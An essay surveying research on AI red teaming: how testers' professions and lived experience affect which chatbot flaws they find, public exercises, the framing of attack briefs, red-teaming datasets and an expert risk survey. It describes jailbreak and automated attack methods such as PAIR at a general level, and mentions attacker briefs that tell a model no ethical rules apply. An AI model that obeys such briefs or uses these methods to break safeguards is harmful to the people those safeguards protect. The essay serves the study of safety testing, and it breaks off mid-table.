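No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested how professional background affects which AI flaws people find. Claims about what each profession adds to a red team therefore rest on case studies, interviews and comparisons of documents. A direct test would give domain experts, security specialists and lay users the same AI system, instructions and amount of time. Judges would then count the real flaws and false alarms in each list without knowing who wrote it.

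Cybersecurity researchers Tuma and Van Der Lee planned their research in three stages. They would first test whether people judge a security analyst's work differently depending on who the analyst is. Then they would test whether an analyst's gender, education, nationality or race affects which threats the analyst finds. Finally, they would give half the participants diversity training and test whether it helped.

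The researchers wanted to encourage more balanced security teams, but they planned to test students individually because, they explained, it is very hard to measure what each woman contributes to a mixed team. The results would therefore not have shown whether a mixed team finds more threats than a uniform one.

In *Impact of Gender on the Evaluation of Security Decisions* (2023), Mbaka and Tuma surveyed 188 computer science students about a company that hosted websites for hackers and refused to remove them. Each student read a response proposed by a security analyst, who was named either "Anna" or "Frank" and described as either senior or junior. The students rated the analyst 3.0 out of 5 on average in all these cases, and their ratings of the proposal differed by at most 0.1. A journal published a version of the study as *Role of Gender in the Evaluation of Security Decisions* (2024).

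The original plan also included communication students, which would have allowed a comparison between fields, but the final study left them out. The result is mildly reassuring about whether computer science students trust a female or junior analyst, but it is not evidence about which threats such an analyst would find.

That was the purpose of the second stage, which Tuma and Mbaka (2022) planned in detail in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*. After about three hours of training, half the students would look for threats in the design of a home-monitoring system. They would use STRIDE, Microsoft's method for finding security threats by type, such as tampering or denial of service. The researchers would compare their lists with a reference analysis. The other half would rank a ready-made list of threats and suggest defences. All the students would be studying computer science, so "background"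 mostly meant their specialism within it, such as AI or security.

No results from this stage seem to have been published. *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025) gives an overview of four papers from the follow-up research, but none of them compares the threats found by people of different backgrounds, and it leaves group performance to future work. Tuma's list of selected publications doesn't include such a comparison either. The researchers may have collected data without publishing them, but the plan's main question has no answer yet.

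An experiment by the same research group suggests that the question would be hard to answer. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared two versions of STRIDE, using 22 groups of students. The groups found between 0 and 10 real threats each and raised between 1 and 63 false alarms. Results differed much less between the two versions than between groups using the same version.

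The standard deviation of the number of real threats was about 3.5. If groups from two professions varied as much, and one profession found two more threats than the other on average, researchers would need about 50 groups from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations could recruit 50 groups of clinicians to test one chatbot. An experiment with five groups from each profession would be much cheaper, but it could easily miss a real difference or show a misleading one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reproducible results, so a single comparison would be weak evidence.

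### Specialists or a mixed panel

Without such experiments, the choice between a narrow panel of specialists and a mixed one depends largely on argument. Specialists can examine a system in more depth, and only they can recognize some failures. Ahmad and colleagues describe how scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could write procedures for biological experiments. A layperson could get the same procedures from the models but wouldn't know whether they would work.

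Security specialists also bring established methods. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams should learn from cybersecurity teams, which have a tested way of imitating realistic attackers and formal rules for conducting an exercise. They add that cybersecurity teams must learn how AI systems fail, and that many AI bugs can't be patched. They argue for merging the two kinds of specialist, so even a fairly narrow panel may need more than one profession.

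Specialists might also raise fewer false alarms. In the STRIDE replication, one group found seven real threats with one false alarm, while another found seven with 63. Someone checking the second group's list would have to read 70 entries instead of eight to learn of the same number of threats. However, all the groups were made up of students, so this difference doesn't show that professional knowledge prevents false alarms.

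Secrecy is a stronger reason to limit a panel when the subject is dangerous. If testers get a chatbot to explain how to make a virus more infectious, their report may contain the explanation. Rao and colleagues warn that malicious actors could exploit any record of how AI systems fail, though their own catalogue contains only public information. Each extra tester is another person who could leak the material. This is a reason to keep the panel small, but even a panel of four can include a virologist, a security engineer and someone who has run a public health laboratory.

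Mixed panels have a better chance of finding flaws that specialists would not think to look for. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI's effects in the real world, recommends red teaming by members of the public to complement expert testing, because it widens the range of risks tested. Spelda and Stritecky add that repeating a red-teaming exercise does not necessarily increase coverage if the organisers assemble the team the same way each time. Neither paper presents new data, but the second point follows from the coverage formula when every new tester has the same weaknesses.

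Adding a profession to a panel may not help much if its members are recruited the same way as everyone else. A company that finds both its engineers and its clinicians through a mailing list about AI safety may get two professions with similar worries. It could instead ask a hospital to nominate clinicians from several departments, and pay those who take part. Some of them would have no particular interest in AI. These clinicians would probably need more training and might raise more false alarms at first.

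The choice also depends on what the company already knows. If it wants to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, it needs people who understand that weapon, but if it wants to know what it has forgotten to test, it needs more than specialists in the risks already on its list. It can also have a mixed panel suggest possible flaws and specialists check them. The specialists would need to hear from whoever suggested a flaw before rejecting it, because a real problem from outside their field can look like a false alarm.

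## What people with direct experience of a harm add

A hospital could nominate a varied group of clinicians to test the medical chatbot without including anyone who has read one of its warnings while ill and frightened. Advocates of broader red teams claim that members of an affected group recognise some harms that others overlook or misread. The claim does not apply to harms that anyone can recognise, such as a chatbot revealing a password.

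The history of social media gives the claim some support. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that many platforms first relied on their own engineers and other employees to decide which content was harmful. These platforms often underestimated the harms that women and ethnic and sexual minorities faced. The essay draws on earlier research and can't separate the effect of who the employees were from the effect of what their employers wanted, but it gives a reason to test the claim on AI.

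### Different tests, different judgements and a right to take part

People who have experienced a harm may think of different tests. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and a partner organisation, describes a community college student who asked a model about her small home town in India. She said that even Google didn't know the town. The model gave a generic answer instead of indicating that it lacked information. An engineer could have run the same test with any obscure town, but might not have thought of it or recognised that the answer was empty.

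Researchers could test whether this happens regularly by repeating the experiment proposed earlier for professions with members of a group and outsiders. They would need to compare which flaws each side found as well as how often its attacks succeeded, because both sides could succeed in 30% of their attacks and find entirely different flaws.

Affected people may also judge the same output differently from outsiders. Researchers can test this by showing the same conversations to randomly chosen people from both groups. A difference would not by itself prove that the affected people were right. Researchers would need other evidence for that, such as evidence that the output upsets or misleads people who come across it in ordinary use.

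Some advocates argue instead that affected people have a right to take part, whatever they find. The number of flaws found can't support or refute this argument, because if benefit claimants have a right to a say in the software that assesses them, they still have it when engineers have already found every flaw. The relevant evidence shows whether participants could change what the panel tested or what the developer fixed.

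### How STAR matched people to groups

In an early test from January 2024, Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,360 conversations in which paid participants tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules. The paper's headcounts conflict. One passage gives 227 red teamers and 308 annotators and arbitrators, and another gives 313 participants, of whom 286 red teamed and 225 annotated.

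Each red teamer received instructions that a program had assembled from up to five parameters:

- the rule to break, such as one against promoting hatred
- how aggressively to attack (low, medium or high)
- a kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the red teamer chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

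The last parameter let the organisers spread the attacks fairly evenly across groups. It also led to a finding that testers with a looser brief could have missed. The chatbot was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but it was more likely to do so about some combinations of race and gender, including some groups of non-White women. A team that tested "women" and "Black people" separately might have concluded that the chatbot treated everyone alike. This finding was due to the instructions, because the organisers planned for outsiders to make half of the attacks on each group.

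In Weidinger and colleagues' study, half of the attempts to make a chatbot attack a group came from members of that group. The researchers expected members to know the stereotypes that a real bigot would use. Where possible, group members also judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule in conversations about their group, and medical professionals judged the medical conversations.

Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings differed by at least two points, an arbitrator from the same group read the conversation and both explanations, then added a third rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings, whereas a majority vote would have discarded the minority view.

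### What matching changed

| Measure | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech conversations judged to break the rule | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| Stereotype conversations judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Out of every hundred hate speech conversations, group members flagged about nine more than outsiders did. For stereotypes the gap was three, which could easily be chance. This is surprising because stereotypes are usually subtler than hate speech, so inside knowledge ought to matter more for them.

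For both rules together, the paper's table lists 45% for members and 39% for outsiders, but its text lists 30% for outsiders. The 30% looks like a mistake because it is far below the outsiders' rate for either rule. The 39% is also slightly below both rates, and an average of the two can't be lower than both, so the size of the overall gap is uncertain.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the organisers tried to send these conversations to members, so the 38% that outsiders annotated may have differed from the rest. For example, outsiders would have judged more of a group's conversations if the organisers had struggled to find annotators for that group.

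The written explanations suggest that members and outsiders objected to different things, rather than members simply being stricter. Members more often objected when the chatbot alluded to a group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot let a user's prejudiced remark pass. Outsiders were also more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer. A panel of only members or only outsiders would therefore miss some objections.

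Some disagreements between annotators were about the wording of the rule and had nothing to do with identity. For example, they differed over whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" it. Arbitrators could see this from the annotators' explanations, and they usually accepted part of each annotator's argument. Arbitration therefore seems a good way to find out why people disagree, though Weidinger and colleagues did not test whether it produced more accurate ratings than other methods.

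The study found no statistically significant advantage for group members over outsiders in attacking the chatbot. This suggests that members are not much better at breaking it, but they may still have found different flaws, because the comparison covered only success rates.

### One member and a whole group

Members of a group disagree with one another, so a company with one member of each group on its panel would get that person's opinion and might mistake it for the group's. Across all the rules in STAR, agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 for a simple yes or no (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). If annotators say yes 45% of the time, two of them give opposite answers for about a quarter of the conversations.

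Identity is also a rough proxy for experience. STAR used four labels for race, so the "Asian" annotators could include a recent refugee from Myanmar and a third-generation Japanese American lawyer. All participants lived in the United States, and all conversations were in English. Even with such broad categories, the organisers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted.

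If only some members have the relevant experience, matching members by race and gender will understate its effect. Suppose that half of the members judging hate speech had experienced that kind of abuse, and the other half flagged 41%, as outsiders did. The experienced half must then have flagged 59% to bring the average to 50%. The real proportions are unknown, but recruiters may learn more by asking about experience than by asking only about race and gender.

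### Red teaming by the targets of a stereotype

A later study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), recruited people in the same way, working with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities, derogatorily called *jibangdae*, and their graduates can face discrimination in hiring, dating and marriage. The prejudice is easy to defend as a judgement of merit, so an outsider might not recognise it as prejudice.

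The researchers excluded seven of the 117 people who expressed interest because they showed possible symptoms of trauma. They also asked applicants to describe unpleasant experiences of the stereotype. After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce harmful content about *jibangdae*. Participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task, took a break with an optional meditation video, and then gave an interview.

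Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some neighbourhoods wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked ChatGPT to write what such a parent might say to a friend after interviewing a *jibangdae* graduate. ChatGPT had the parent call the candidate shabby and lacking in confidence, though the prompt mentioned neither trait.

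The seriousness of this flaw is debatable, since the tutor had asked for a prejudiced character. Participants called some answers ambiguous because their prompts had asked for the stereotype too directly. The researchers had also supplied optional templates, and the most popular one had the chatbot play a prejudiced person. The attempts therefore reflect the templates as well as the participants' experience.

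Other answers are better evidence for the value of that experience. Some described discrimination against *jibangdae* graduates as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it through their own efforts. Participants consistently called this harmful because it treated an injustice as a personal problem. An outsider could easily mistake the same answer for realistic careers advice and pass it, or misdefine the flaw as a matter of tone.

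Participants also often blamed the chatbot for failing to challenge a prejudiced remark. In STAR, outsiders seemed more likely to make this complaint. The studies had different rules and covered different kinds of prejudice, so the findings may not conflict, but affected people may not object to the same things everywhere.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, and participants judged their own success. Participants more sensitive to bias reported more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49), but someone who sees bias more readily would count more successes even if the model's answers were identical. Several participants believed that outsiders couldn't have asked such deep questions, but the researchers left a direct comparison of insiders and outsiders to future work. They also cite STAR as evidence that group members rate the same conversations about stereotypes as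 more harmful, although the significant difference in STAR was for hate speech.

### The cost to participants

Participants' distress rose sharply during the session. The average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 20 participants would have felt worse afterwards. Negative emotions increased by a similar amount. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group, though the change in how they saw their group was only just statistically significant. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

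Five participants had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One felt their heart pounding and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. Others told the interviewers that the chatbot's replies seemed to reflect what society secretly thought of them, because it had learned from so many people's writing. Even a participant whose attacks all failed described feeling ashamed of repeatedly trying to make ChatGPT agree that *jibangdae* students were inferior.

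Before the study, that participant had rated the stereotype as "not uncomfortable at all", as had another who later called the experience painful and unsettling. Two cases are weak evidence, but organisers should not rely on a screening question to identify who will be hurt.

Yet 14 of the 20 participants wanted more than 45 minutes, and most were willing to take part again. They said they were proud of their successful attacks, better understood how easily they could manipulate a chatbot, and felt they were protecting others like themselves. People in general might be less positive, because these participants had all volunteered after a warning about offensive content and gave their accounts to the researchers straight after the session.

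Without a control group, the study can't show how much of the distress came from belonging to the targeted group. People outside that group might also feel worse after 45 minutes of provoking abuse. The study also didn't follow participants over time, so the effects could have faded by the next morning or lasted for months. Professional red teamers would face such material far more often than these participants did.

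### Public exercises, 2024 to 2026

Public red-teaming exercises can reach people a developer would never think to invite. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three exercises from 2024, which some of them helped to run: two in the United States and one led by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The Singapore exercise ran again in 2026 on a different subject.

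| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Online pilot for the US standards agency NIST, September–October 2024 | 457 people enrolled; open to any US resident aged 18 or over | Whether a meal planner gave harmful advice, a travel adviser made errors and a film and TV guide revealed spoilers |
| Event at CAMLIS, a US security conference, October 2024 | Two teams chosen from the pilot's 30 top scorers | Office software that used generative AI |
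| Singapore challenge, November–December 2024 | 54 experts from nine Asian countries, then over 300 people online | Stereotypes in four language models |
| Singapore challenge, 2026 | Over 80 people from 14 Asian countries | Leaks of data from AI apps |

Anyone eligible could join the NIST pilot, but the organisers specifically invited people such as AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers and software engineers. Those invitations might well produce a good mix of professions, but they are less likely to attract someone who knows from having an eating disorder which advice from a meal planner would be dangerous. Choosing the top scorers for the next event then favoured people who had broken the most rules in the pilot's three scenarios, whether or not they found flaws that others missed.

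Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises provide a diverse and capable red team that understands local norms. Their short paper describes the participants but reports few of the flaws they found, and it doesn't compare those flaws with the findings of a developer's own team.

According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, the in-person event alone produced over 1,000 successful prompts in English and regional languages. Campaign Asia, a trade publication, reports that 86.1% of the biased answers in the study took only one prompt. Ordinary users could therefore have come across them without trying to break the models. The tests covered models from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence of how current models behave.

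Language is probably the strongest reason to include local participants. A tester who can't read Thai can't notice an insult in Thai, however skilled they are at attacking models. But being fluent in a language is different from having direct experience of a harm, and the in-person participants were experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology. The six from Japan came from two leading universities, a national research centre, the country's AI safety institute and an industry association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). They would be well placed to notice errors about Japanese culture, but might be less likely to notice contempt for people who attended less prestigious universities.

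### What participants could decide

The Singapore organisers gave participants some influence over the tests. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes online workshops in which participants discussed possible types of bias. IMDA then shortlisted those that mattered most to their countries, including gender, religion and national identity. When the exercise opened to the public online, IMDA asked the new participants to produce the same kinds of stereotype. People who joined at that stage with experience of a different kind of stereotype had less chance to add it.

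Participants at other events had less say. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events, found that organisers invited the public only to test systems that companies had already built. A participant could report, for example, that a benefits office's chatbot insulted claimants, but could not argue against using a chatbot before it was built. At DEF CON, a hacking conference whose 2023 public exercise drew over 2,000 people, the organisers also chose the 21 types of flaw for participants to find.

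Some participants needed more help than they got. At an event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, one participant thought most people in the room were beginners and compared the experience to giving "caviar to a baby". A person may know a harm well and still fail to demonstrate it in an hour with unfamiliar software. Kim and colleagues' participants also struggled until their first success, then improved quickly. Organisers who want to benefit from participants' experience should probably give them time to practise before counting what they find.

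This partly answers an AI governance expert's complaint, in Singh and colleagues' interviews, that companies were recruiting people "off the street" and trusting their results. The expert was right that testing takes skill, but people can learn to write prompts in an afternoon, much less time than it would take to teach an engineer what it is like to live with a stigma.

Confidentiality agreements can discourage participants from telling developers about flaws they have noticed. Some contracted red teamers told Singh and colleagues that they avoided raising a safety problem with the company because doing so might bring it under the agreement and stop them from discussing it publicly later. Developers do need some secrecy for unreleased models, but an agreement that lets testers speak after a fixed period would remove much of their reason to stay silent.

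### Participation for show

A company can improve its reputation by inviting affected people, then ignore what they report. Consultants told Singh and colleagues that developers rarely explained what they had done about the findings. One remembered hearing that the developer might use the team's prompts to update its safety filters, but never learned whether it had. A student at DEF CON worried that the companies looked good for gathering feedback from communities while "they're just harvesting data".

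If a company doesn't tell participants what it did with their reports, they can't correct a developer who has misunderstood them, though the company may have acted. For example, if a tester reports that a chatbot discourages *jibangdae* graduates from applying for jobs, the developer might filter out the word *jibangdae*. The chatbot would then refuse to discuss the discrimination at all, and the tester would probably have objected if asked.

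*Experimental Publics*, a paper on public participation in red teaming, distinguishes instrumental from deliberative feedback. Roughly, instrumental feedback helps a developer improve a model, while deliberative feedback lets participants help decide what the model should do and whether it is acceptable. An exercise can collect useful information and still give participants no say in decisions, so a long list of flaws should not satisfy anyone who defends participation as a right. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) similarly argues that a more diverse red team is only one part of accountability and can't replace enforceable rights.

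One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees, who had helped to organise a public event, argued instead that the public doesn't want to be involved in the details of AI design and just wants protection. That may be true of most people most of the time, as it is of aircraft design. The argument is weaker when the developer doesn't know what people need protection from, or when a group has reason to distrust those who promise to protect it.

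### Who carries the burden

Asking people to find the flaws that already harm them gives them extra work. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised communities to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative, and that companies may rely unfairly on minority employees. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees, who works on online violence against women, said that people in that field often "end up being" the ones asked to test AI systems. If the same few people test every system, they may tire of it, and the panels lose variety.

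Paying participants helps, though many public exercises rely on volunteers. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of up to two and a half hours, gave the full amount to participants who stopped early, and had a counselling psychologist watch for signs of distress. Gillespie and colleagues say organisers shouldn't conclude that an event was safe just because nobody used the therapists on call, since people may avoid asking for help.

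Organisers could also change what they ask affected people to do. In STAR, members of a group were not measurably better at attacking the chatbot, but they did judge some of its answers differently. A panel might therefore ask them to suggest what to test and to judge a sample of the results, and leave most of the attacking to others. This would spare them hours of trying to provoke insults about themselves, though they would still have to read some. (An AI model playing the part of an affected person would spare them even that, but only if it knew what they know.)

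Outsiders might miss follow-up questions that an insider would ask. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study often decided what to ask next by noticing when an answer made them uneasy, and some found attacking the chatbot empowering. Organisers could let each person choose between attacking, judging and helping to write the brief. They should record who did what, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a finding came from the participants' experience or from the instructions.

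## How instructions, categories and scales define what counts as a flaw

The participants who got ChatGPT to insult *jibangdae* graduates were looking for that prejudice because their instructions named it. If one of them had noticed ChatGPT inventing a court case, the finding would have had no obvious place in the results. Before a panel meets, organisers set the scope, suggest examples, define success and often supply the categories into which every finding must fit.

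*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reproduces several real briefs. In 2021, Meta asked crowdworkers to get a chatbot to use offensive language, which it divided into hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. Workers marked whether each reply would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online, and Meta told them to disregard factual errors. A worker who saw the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine was supposed to ignore it. Anthropic's looser 2022 brief asked people to "make the AI behave badly" and choose their own topics, but it also suggested four, such as asking for instructions on robbing a bank. People short of ideas may well have started with those.

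### How much past instructions varied

That paper covers 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with AI attackers. Their instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, examples, definitions of harm, required expertise, time limits and payment. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some didn't define what counted as harmful. The exercises with people lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the same kind of harm with instructions that had almost nothing in common.

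Briefs for people usually opened with an objective and often listed things not to do. Briefs for AI attackers often included a statement that no ethical rules applied to the model. The researchers could only study what organisers had published, and many reports mention red teaming without giving the instructions. Organisers may also have changed how people understood the task by answering questions in person.

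### A simulation with 45 sets of instructions

To measure the effect of such differences, the researchers kept the attacker the same and changed only its instructions:

1. They took five real briefs written for people: Anthropic's, Meta's, the one from the *jibangdae* study, and one each from the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute.
2. A language model rewrote each brief to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were "physical harm", "loss of life", and loss of life with home production of the poison ricin as an example. This gave 45 briefs.
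3. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each brief and refined them with PAIR, an automated method that repeatedly revises a prompt.
4. Five target models received the attacks. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results.
5. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

| Feature of the brief | Successful attacks |
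|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named more narrowly | 16.1% |
| Harm named narrowly, with a specific case | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The averages for level of detail obscure opposite trends across harm categories. As the brief became more specific, the attack success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded under the broad brief for physical harm but only about 5% under the narrower ones, apparently because naming deadly harms made the model refuse. A team told to look only for the gravest harms might therefore overestimate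 a model's safety.

However, the narrower briefs also changed the subject. Under "autonomy", the middle level was loss of copyright and the most specific case was reproducing a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. A company that tests whether a model will copy a novel learns little about whether the model would pressure users into a decision. Some of the apparent effect of detail could therefore come from the change of subject.

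The results for examples and definitions are weaker still, because the researchers did not vary the two independently. Only two of the five original briefs contained examples (Anthropic's and the UK institute's), and only two defined harm (Meta's and the UK institute's). The UK brief is in both pairs, so the gap between 21.7% for examples and 15.1% for definitions reflects the difference between Anthropic's brief and Meta's. If all the briefs produced similar numbers of usable attacks, those written under Anthropic's brief must have succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those written under Meta's. But Meta's brief also included instructions to avoid clearly offensive wording and to keep messages under 30 words, either of which could have weakened the attacks. The researchers acknowledge that differences like these may explain part of the result.

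The overall effect was moderate. Changing the harm named in the brief typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. Shifts of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Neither estimate is precise, because the study covered only three harms and five targets. The four features in the table explained about 6% of the variation in the researchers' statistical model, and adding the target, the harm and the original brief raised this to 10%. Whether a particular attack worked therefore depended mostly on other things. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

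The researchers conclude that coverage is largely a design decision. This is true in the sense that nobody can expect a team to report harms it was told to ignore. But the experiment, like STAR's comparison of attackers, measured only how often attacks succeeded, so it doesn't show how many different flaws a team with a better brief would have found.

### Whether simulated red teamers can stand for people

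No people took part in the simulation, and the researchers say it can't replace research with people. Some of its results probably carry over to people, though. If GLM-5.2 refuses requests about deadly poisons, it will refuse them from a person too, so a brief that sends people towards such requests should also produce more refusals.

Effects on the attacker are less likely to carry over to people. The researchers suggest that definitions lowered success because a formal definition of harm may trigger an AI attacker's own safety training. A crowdworker has no such training, and reading a definition of hate speech might improve their attacks by showing them what to look for. Language models also react to meaningless formatting changes that most people would ignore. The main simulation used one attacker throughout, whereas the members of a real panel would read the same brief differently. For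 example, a security engineer and a nurse who were both told to find "physical harm" would probably start by testing different things.

Older research on people gives some reason to expect that instructions affect which flaws testers find, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Psychologists have long known that the wording of a problem can change people's decisions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews research which found that telling people to "be creative" can help them produce ideas, depending on the rest of the instructions. That research also found a trade-off between how much information people receive and how varied their ideas are. An experiment could measure the effect on testers by randomly giving them different briefs for the same chatbot and counting the distinct flaws each group finds.

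Readers can learn very little from a success rate without knowing what instructions the testers received. Organisers can publish those instructions, as the researchers recommend, or at least describe them along the 13 dimensions when publishing the text would be dangerous. STAR's parameterised instructions, for example, show which rules and groups the testers targeted.

### How dataset builders decide what counts as harm

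A brief affects one exercise, but if the resulting prompts become a dataset, the brief's assumptions carry over into every test that uses the dataset. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used online data and code platforms to find 107 people who had created or reused such datasets. They invited 76 and interviewed 22, of whom twelve had created a dataset and ten had reused one. All 22 had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, where companies keep much of their red teaming confidential, so the interviews are mainly evidence about academic red teaming.

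Builders of well-known datasets have defined harm differently. In Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' comparison, HH-RLHF relies on people's preferences between a model's answers, AdvBench on whether an answer violates the model's safety constraints, and HarmBench on a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. A companion chatbot that encourages dependence could pass all three tests, because its users may prefer the warmer answer, each reply may satisfy the safety constraints, and dependence doesn't fit the listed harms well.

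The format of a dataset can also exclude a harm. Nineteen of the 22 practitioners worked only with single prompts and replies. A flaw that develops over months of conversation can't appear in such data, whatever categories the builder chooses.

Twenty of the 22 practitioners saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. They judged their work by attack success rate, variety and "coverage", by which they meant the share of possible queries they had tried. A dataset could include thousands of ways to ask for a bomb recipe and still test for only one flaw. Several practitioners knew that prompts can differ by just a few words, so they also wanted variety. The other two saw red teaming as a classification problem, in which a program detects content that matches a definition of harm fixed in advance.

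Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this split to academic training, linking the search view to reinforcement learning and the classification view to natural language processing. Their figures give this explanation limited support, since fourteen participants described their expertise as language models or language processing but only two took the classification view.

Circumstances also influenced what people studied. One practitioner became interested after seeing Reddit users get ChatGPT to explain robbery, and another collected posts from a forum where users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. Others started from the requirements of the EU's AI Act or from a competition. These starting points favour harms that users already discuss or regulators already name. One participant disliked rewriting prompts because it contributed little technically. Thinking of new harms may likewise bring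 a researcher less credit than inventing a faster attack.

People who reuse a dataset adopt its creator's categories along with its prompts. If those categories omit dependence, ten later studies using the same data will omit it too, and their agreement could look like independent evidence that a model is safe.

### A survey that asked for numbers

A red teamer who finds something unexpected can usually describe it in words. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues could also write comments, but most readers will see only the numerical results, which had to fit the survey's categories and scales.

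Of the 272 experts, 68% were men, and 79% of those who gave a location were in Europe or North America. Each expert chose areas of expertise from the 24 risks and rated severity only for those. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

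For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. The severity rubric described each level for ten types of harm.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks had the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5 each. Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts, including environmental harm, which had the fewest self-declared experts. Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in, so comparisons between risks are partly comparisons between groups of experts with different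 worries.

### A risk with no place in the rubric

One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare and rights of AI systems that might be sentient, but none of the ten types of harm covered harm to an AI system. The instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate".

The experts' comments show that they answered different questions. One thought there was almost certainly no risk, but that if there was, developers might cause more suffering than all factory farming. Another thought current systems were probably irrelevant to welfare and worried that people who mistakenly believed otherwise would make harmful decisions. Averaging these answers mixes harm to AI systems with harm to humans who are mistaken about them. The form caused this problem by defining the risk poorly, since the experts understood the issue well enough to explain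 it in writing.

The questions about who was vulnerable had the same problem, because the list of possible victims contained only people and institutions. Saeri and colleagues reported the AI welfare ratings in the supplementary materials instead of the main figures, and warned readers not to take the low ratings to mean that the risk was unimportant. That was sensible, but the paper's summary still includes AI welfare when it says that all 24 risks had more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

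### Why overreliance ranked both eighth and twentieth

Overreliance ranked eighth as a top concern but 20th by severity, and Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The severity rank is the better guide if risks outside an expert's own field seemed more striking, but the concern rank is better if the rubric was incomplete.

The rubric has no column for psychological harm, which suggests that it was incomplete, especially as the paper describes it as covering effects on wellbeing. A suicide caused by dependence on a chatbot would count as physical harm, but if a million people became lonelier and less able to make decisions, an expert would have to record that in another column or leave it out.

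The public data could help decide between the explanations. If the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance also often named it as a top concern, the difference in rank would be hard to attribute to people without that expertise. Small differences in score might also contribute, since the five most severe risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. At least at the top, a tiny change in a risk's average could move it several places.

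Experts also raised emotional dependence under several categories. It officially belonged under overreliance, along with misuse of AI in medical emergencies. But one expert mentioned suicides linked to daily use of AI as a therapist when rating "loss of human agency and autonomy", and another mentioned "LLM psychosis", a popular term for delusions linked to chatbot use, under "false or misleading information". An expert rating overreliance wrote about lawyers who had submitted invented citations to courts. A developer who read only the overreliance score would miss some of the concern about emotional dependence, and the score would also reflect concern about legal research.

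### Where a catastrophe begins

The rubric also had to make deaths comparable with money. These are its upper three levels:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million–$10 billion |
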